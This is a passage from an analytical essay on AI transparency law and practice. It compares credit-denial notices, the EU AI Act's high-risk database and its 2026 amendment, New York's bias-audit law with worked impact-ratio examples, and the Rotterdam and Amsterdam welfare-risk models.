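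A simpler model is easier to understand, but its errors are not necessarily easier to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had laypeople estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a small, clear model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

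Binns and colleagues (2018) gave people different styles of explanation for decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The style affected how fair the decisions seemed mainly when participants could compare several styles. When each person saw only one, the circumstances of the case mattered more. A real applicant gets one explanation, so the company's choice of style may affect her sense of fairness less than designers hope.

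Yurrita and colleagues (2023) distinguished the effects of explanations from those of being able to contest a decision, using a loan scenario with 267 participants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either perception. The two benefits added up without strengthening each other, which suggests that a good explanation can't replace an appeal.

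No participant in the four studies had a real decision of their own at stake. Someone who has just lost a job opportunity has more reason to read closely, and she knows facts about her own career that no participant could know about a fictional borrower. She might therefore spot a missing second page that the participants would have overlooked. But she couldn't tell from her own result that the ranker penalises women, because that takes many people's results.

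### Fifty years of credit-denial notices

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The rule that Chung and colleagues quote requires them to state the specific principal reasons, and telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. If the same rule applied to hiring, an employer could not lawfully tell a rejected applicant only that their application ranked below the cut-off.

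In practice, the rule is more permissive than Chung and colleagues believe. They think it excludes any black-box system whose main factors nobody can isolate, but the official commentary on the rule allows various methods of selecting the reasons. The two it describes compare the applicant's points with either the average of all applicants or the average of those at or just above the pass mark. The table above shows that these two comparisons can yield different main reasons for the same refusal. US regulators have thus accepted for decades that a lender may choose between them.

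The commentary also states that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence", for example, without adding that it was too short. An applicant could easily tell how a career gap counted, but would have to guess what was wrong with their "employment history".

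The notices are most useful for correcting facts. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives people who are refused because of a credit report a free copy and the right to dispute errors in it. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, about one in five consumers had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough to mean worse loan terms. The researchers helped participants check their reports, so the study measured how common errors are rather than how often a notice leads someone to look for them. It also covered only errors in the data, and if the data are right but the lender's rule is unfair, the borrower learns from the notice only which factor to complain about.

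### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers hiring. It entitles affected people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Such an explanation is closer to the model's workings than the "role" and "main elements" covered by Article 86. But the qualification gives makers of opaque systems an excuse like the one the CJEU rejected when it held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain.

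Colorado's AI law, as signed in 2024, borrowed from the credit rules. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI contributed, and the type and sources of the data. The person could then have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before those duties took effect, under pressure to rewrite it. Unlike Article 86, the 2024 text would have required someone at the logistics company to read the missing second page once the applicant had pointed out that it was missing.

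## What do public registers and published audits reveal?

Journalists, trade unions or researchers might find a bias in the CV ranker that no single applicant could see, if they knew which employers use it and how it performs. Lawmakers have tried to give outsiders this information through public registers of AI systems and published audits.

### The EU database

The European Commission's *Article 49* lists who must register in a central EU database before a system goes on sale or into use:

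- providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III
- providers who have concluded that their listed system is not high-risk
- public authorities that deploy a listed high-risk system, and anyone acting on their behalf

Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

The software firm's entry must include the ranker's trade name, its purpose, the countries where it is available, and a "basic and concise description" of its data and operating logic. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* also requires a copy of the declaration of conformity and the electronic instructions for use. The instructions are the most valuable part of the entry. The firm writes them for employers, but anyone can read them in the database, including the miss rates of 18% and 12% if the firm includes them.

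However, the applicant needs to know the ranker's name to find the entry. Article 26 does not expressly require the logistics company to name the product in its notice, and the company, as a private employer, does not register anything. If a city council had rejected her, she could look up the council, follow the link to the firm's entry, and read a summary of the council's fundamental rights impact assessment.

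The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the register to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could compare hundreds of hiring tools. Recital 131, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds keyword searches and the registration of substantial modifications. But many tools that rank applicants will be missing at first, because systems already on the market have a grace period.

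#### The closed section

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems used for these purposes, have shorter entries in a section of the register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

| Information | CV ranker | High-risk system for police or border guards | Listed system that its provider considers not high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
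| Provider, name, purpose and status | Public | Closed section | Public |
| Countries where it is available | Public | Closed section | No longer required |
| Data used and operating logic | Public | Not required | Not required |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Public | Not required | Not required |
| Condition for the exemption | Does not apply | Does not apply | Public |
| Reasons why the condition is met | Does not apply | Does not apply | No longer required |

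The closed section of the register contains less information about a police system than the public section contains about a system that ranks CVs, so a supervisor has to request the rest from the provider. A police force that registers its use of a system does not have to add the summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. If the provider of a police system claims an exemption, the closed entry does not include the condition the provider relies on.

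There are good reasons to hide details that would help a suspect evade detection, but the public can't even learn from the closed section that a given system exists.

#### Is the database running?

The duty to register has formally applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*). But the Commission does not expect to open the database until the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*). Like the right to an explanation, the duty arguably applies to no systems until the high-risk classification takes effect in December 2027.

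A trial version of the EU's database of high-risk AI systems is online. Its home page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes it as the official database but labels it "POC", for proof of concept. In August 2026, the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page listed 23 systems, which look like test data. For example, the entry for "Break Down System" gives the information the system uses as "ABC". The Commission's *Deployments* page listed 22 uses by organisations including "Demo Deployer" and "six-seven".

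One of the trial entries for hiring describes its input only as "data of candidates". A real provider might try the same wording, since Annex VIII requires only a basic description.

### What the 2026 compromise removed

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system for a listed use, such as hiring, is not high-risk. The system must meet one of four conditions, for instance that it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment by people. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a CV ranker should not qualify for this exemption. But the provider makes this decision alone, and a firm wanting to avoid the strict rules might argue that its ranker only prepares the recruiter's work.

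The Commission proposed to stop requiring these providers to register. The IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become an enforcement loophole. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* reports that the final amendment kept the duty but reduced the information required. The amendment deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B.

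In the original text, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, point 7 was a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. Point 9 listed the member states where the system was available.

Suppose a firm claims the exemption for its CV ranker. Under the old rules, its entry might have read: "Preparatory task. The tool sorts applications, but a recruiter reads every one. Available in Germany and Poland." A journalist could have asked the firm's customers whether their recruiters read every application, and a Polish trade union could have searched for tools available in Poland. Under the new rules, the entry gives only "Preparatory task" and the intended purpose. A reader may still notice that a tool for ranking applicants is unlikely to qualify for an exemption, but has no factual claim to check.

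Recital 22 of the amending regulation justifies the cut as reducing costs without weakening protection. Providers must still document their assessment before the sale, and national authorities can request it. I find the cost argument weak for point 7, because a firm that has already written the assessment needs only a few minutes to summarise it. The summary would also have let outsiders see a decision that may now go unchecked unless an authority becomes suspicious.

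### Registers that already exist

Governments have more experience with registers of their own algorithms. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, without a general legal duty to use it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Some were still experiments, so not all of the unregistered systems were in use. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems, so register entries for those systems could not have included a risk assessment.

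The British Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is more demanding than Annex VIII. Its template covers how well a tool performs, what people do with its output, and what risks the department has identified. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024 but had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to a March 2025 report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The public learned of one important result through a freedom of information request rather than a published record. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis of a tool for detecting benefit fraud, and the *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

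New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its March 2026 list included a record number of tools. That could mean agencies use more tools, report more of them, or both.

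There is little evidence on who reads such registers. In 2021, the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised the first municipal registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki for informing residents about systems without letting them decide whether the city should use them. Someone who is refused a benefit is more likely to start from the refusal letter than from a register, so a register entry probably helps them most if the letter links to it.

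### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires something that none of these registers guarantees, which is test results by race and sex. It has applied since July 2023 to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city. They have three duties:

1. An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit within the year before the tool is used.
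2. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website.
3. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The notice must also let candidates request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

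The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't require employers to act on a disparity. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

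For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can be far from how employers use the scores. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the logistics company:

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (top 200) | 96 of 200 | 104 of 200 | 0.92 |
| Read by the recruiter (top 20) | 5 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 0.33 |

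The company would publish a ratio of 0.92, although men are three times as likely as women to have a recruiter read their CV. The ratio also doesn't account for who was suitable, so the software firm's own test would give a perfect ratio of 1 even though the ranker missed more of the suitable women than of the suitable men.

#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They knew of no central collection kept by the city, and employers posted their audits in different places on their websites. Some employers and auditors overwrote old audits by publishing new ones at the same web address, so an applicant disputing a rejection from the previous year might be unable to find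 the audit that applied at the time.

Most of the audits appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the results often depended on people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. Suppose 100 of 400 men and 90 of 400 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 applicants, 40 of whom advance, have not stated their sex. If these 200 were 100 men and 100 women, and all 40 who advanced were men, the true rates would be 28% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.64. This is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could breach the rule once missing data is considered.

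They also criticise audits for combining data in opaque ways and for using "test data". An average over many employers can hide a serious disparity at one of them. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the tool and what evidence to collect. They also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. An audit of the CV ranker's scores would miss any bias in the recruiter's choice from the top 20, while an audit of the whole process might make it hard to tell whether the software or the recruiter had caused a disparity.

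#### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). It is tempting to conclude that the other 373 broke the law by not publishing an audit, but there are several possible explanations:

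- The employer used no automated tool, or none for jobs in the city.
- It had stopped using one. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers did so because of the law.
- It used a tool but had decided that the law did not cover it.
- It had published an audit that the students could not find.
- It had broken the law.

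The third explanation is hard to rule out because the law defines covered tools narrowly. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the original proposal would have covered most tools, but the final law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions that people have reached. The logistics company could publish nothing, arguing that its recruiter considers the ranking together with experience and references. The same ranking tool is high-risk in the EU even if recruiters can override it.

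Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The published results may also be unrepresentative. In the 13 different audit reports the team collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with bad results were more likely to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

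#### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists mishandled complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies among the reasons. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to Langley. These violations are unproven, but the difference suggests that at least some of the missing audits in the earlier study were breaches.

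The department depended mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters never reached the department. According to a summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Even with a better helpline, applicants who don't know that a tool ranked them would have no reason to complain, so the employers that disclosed the least were the least likely to be investigated.

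DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The EU database would give an authority a list of products to start from, which New York lacks, but the EU does not make private employers publish information about the tools they use, as New York does. A law that combined both approaches could require each employer to link to the database entry for its tool and file its audit in a central archive that keeps old versions.

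### Rotterdam: outsiders with the model itself

A system's owner usually decides what goes into its register entry, and often influences what an auditor measures. In Rotterdam, however, journalists could examine a machine-learning model themselves. The city had used it to give about 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score and help choose whom to investigate for breaking benefit rules. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after its own court of audit warned of possible bias.

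Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and its code through freedom of information requests, and the city released the training data by accident. In 2023 it published its analysis with the magazine *WIRED*. An entry in the style of Annex VIII might have read: "Estimates the risk of benefit irregularities from personal, household and employment data." That would have been correct, but the journalists could find out far more:

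- The model used 315 characteristics, including caseworkers' subjective judgements about a person.
- It reduced some written comments to whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism could have the same effect on the score.
- When the journalists changed one characteristic at a time and ran the model again, they found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

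A provider could have left all three out of a register entry without writing anything false. A tester with only scores would also struggle to find the second, because scores do not show how the software prepared the comments. An interview with the developers might have uncovered it, but only if someone had thought to ask about it.

Even full access could not reveal how many rule-breakers the city had missed among people it had not investigated, because the training data covered only 12,707 people it had already investigated. Publishing everything also puts people's privacy at risk. The accidentally released data described thousands of people on welfare who had not agreed to its release. Letting journalists or researchers use the data under supervision, without taking it away, would have allowed the same tests with less risk to those people.

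Rotterdam was unusually open and received worse publicity than cities that had refused similar requests. Other authorities could easily conclude that they should refuse too, which is a reason to require such access by law.

### Amsterdam: a pilot that the city stopped

Amsterdam tried to avoid such mistakes with Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to review more closely. The model was interpretable and used 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality or gender. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. It also gave Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* access to the system and its test results. They published their investigation in June 2025.

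The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers then changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it showed no clear advantage over caseworkers. The city ended the project that November.

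A register entry written just before the pilot could have truthfully described an interpretable model, a successful correction for bias and no use of nationality, without warning readers of the failure that followed. The pilot provided the decisive evidence, more than a year before the journalists published theirs. Because the city had been open with councillors and welfare recipients about its aims, they could hold it to those aims when the results came in. That openness also lets other cities learn from a failure that Amsterdam might otherwise have kept to itself.
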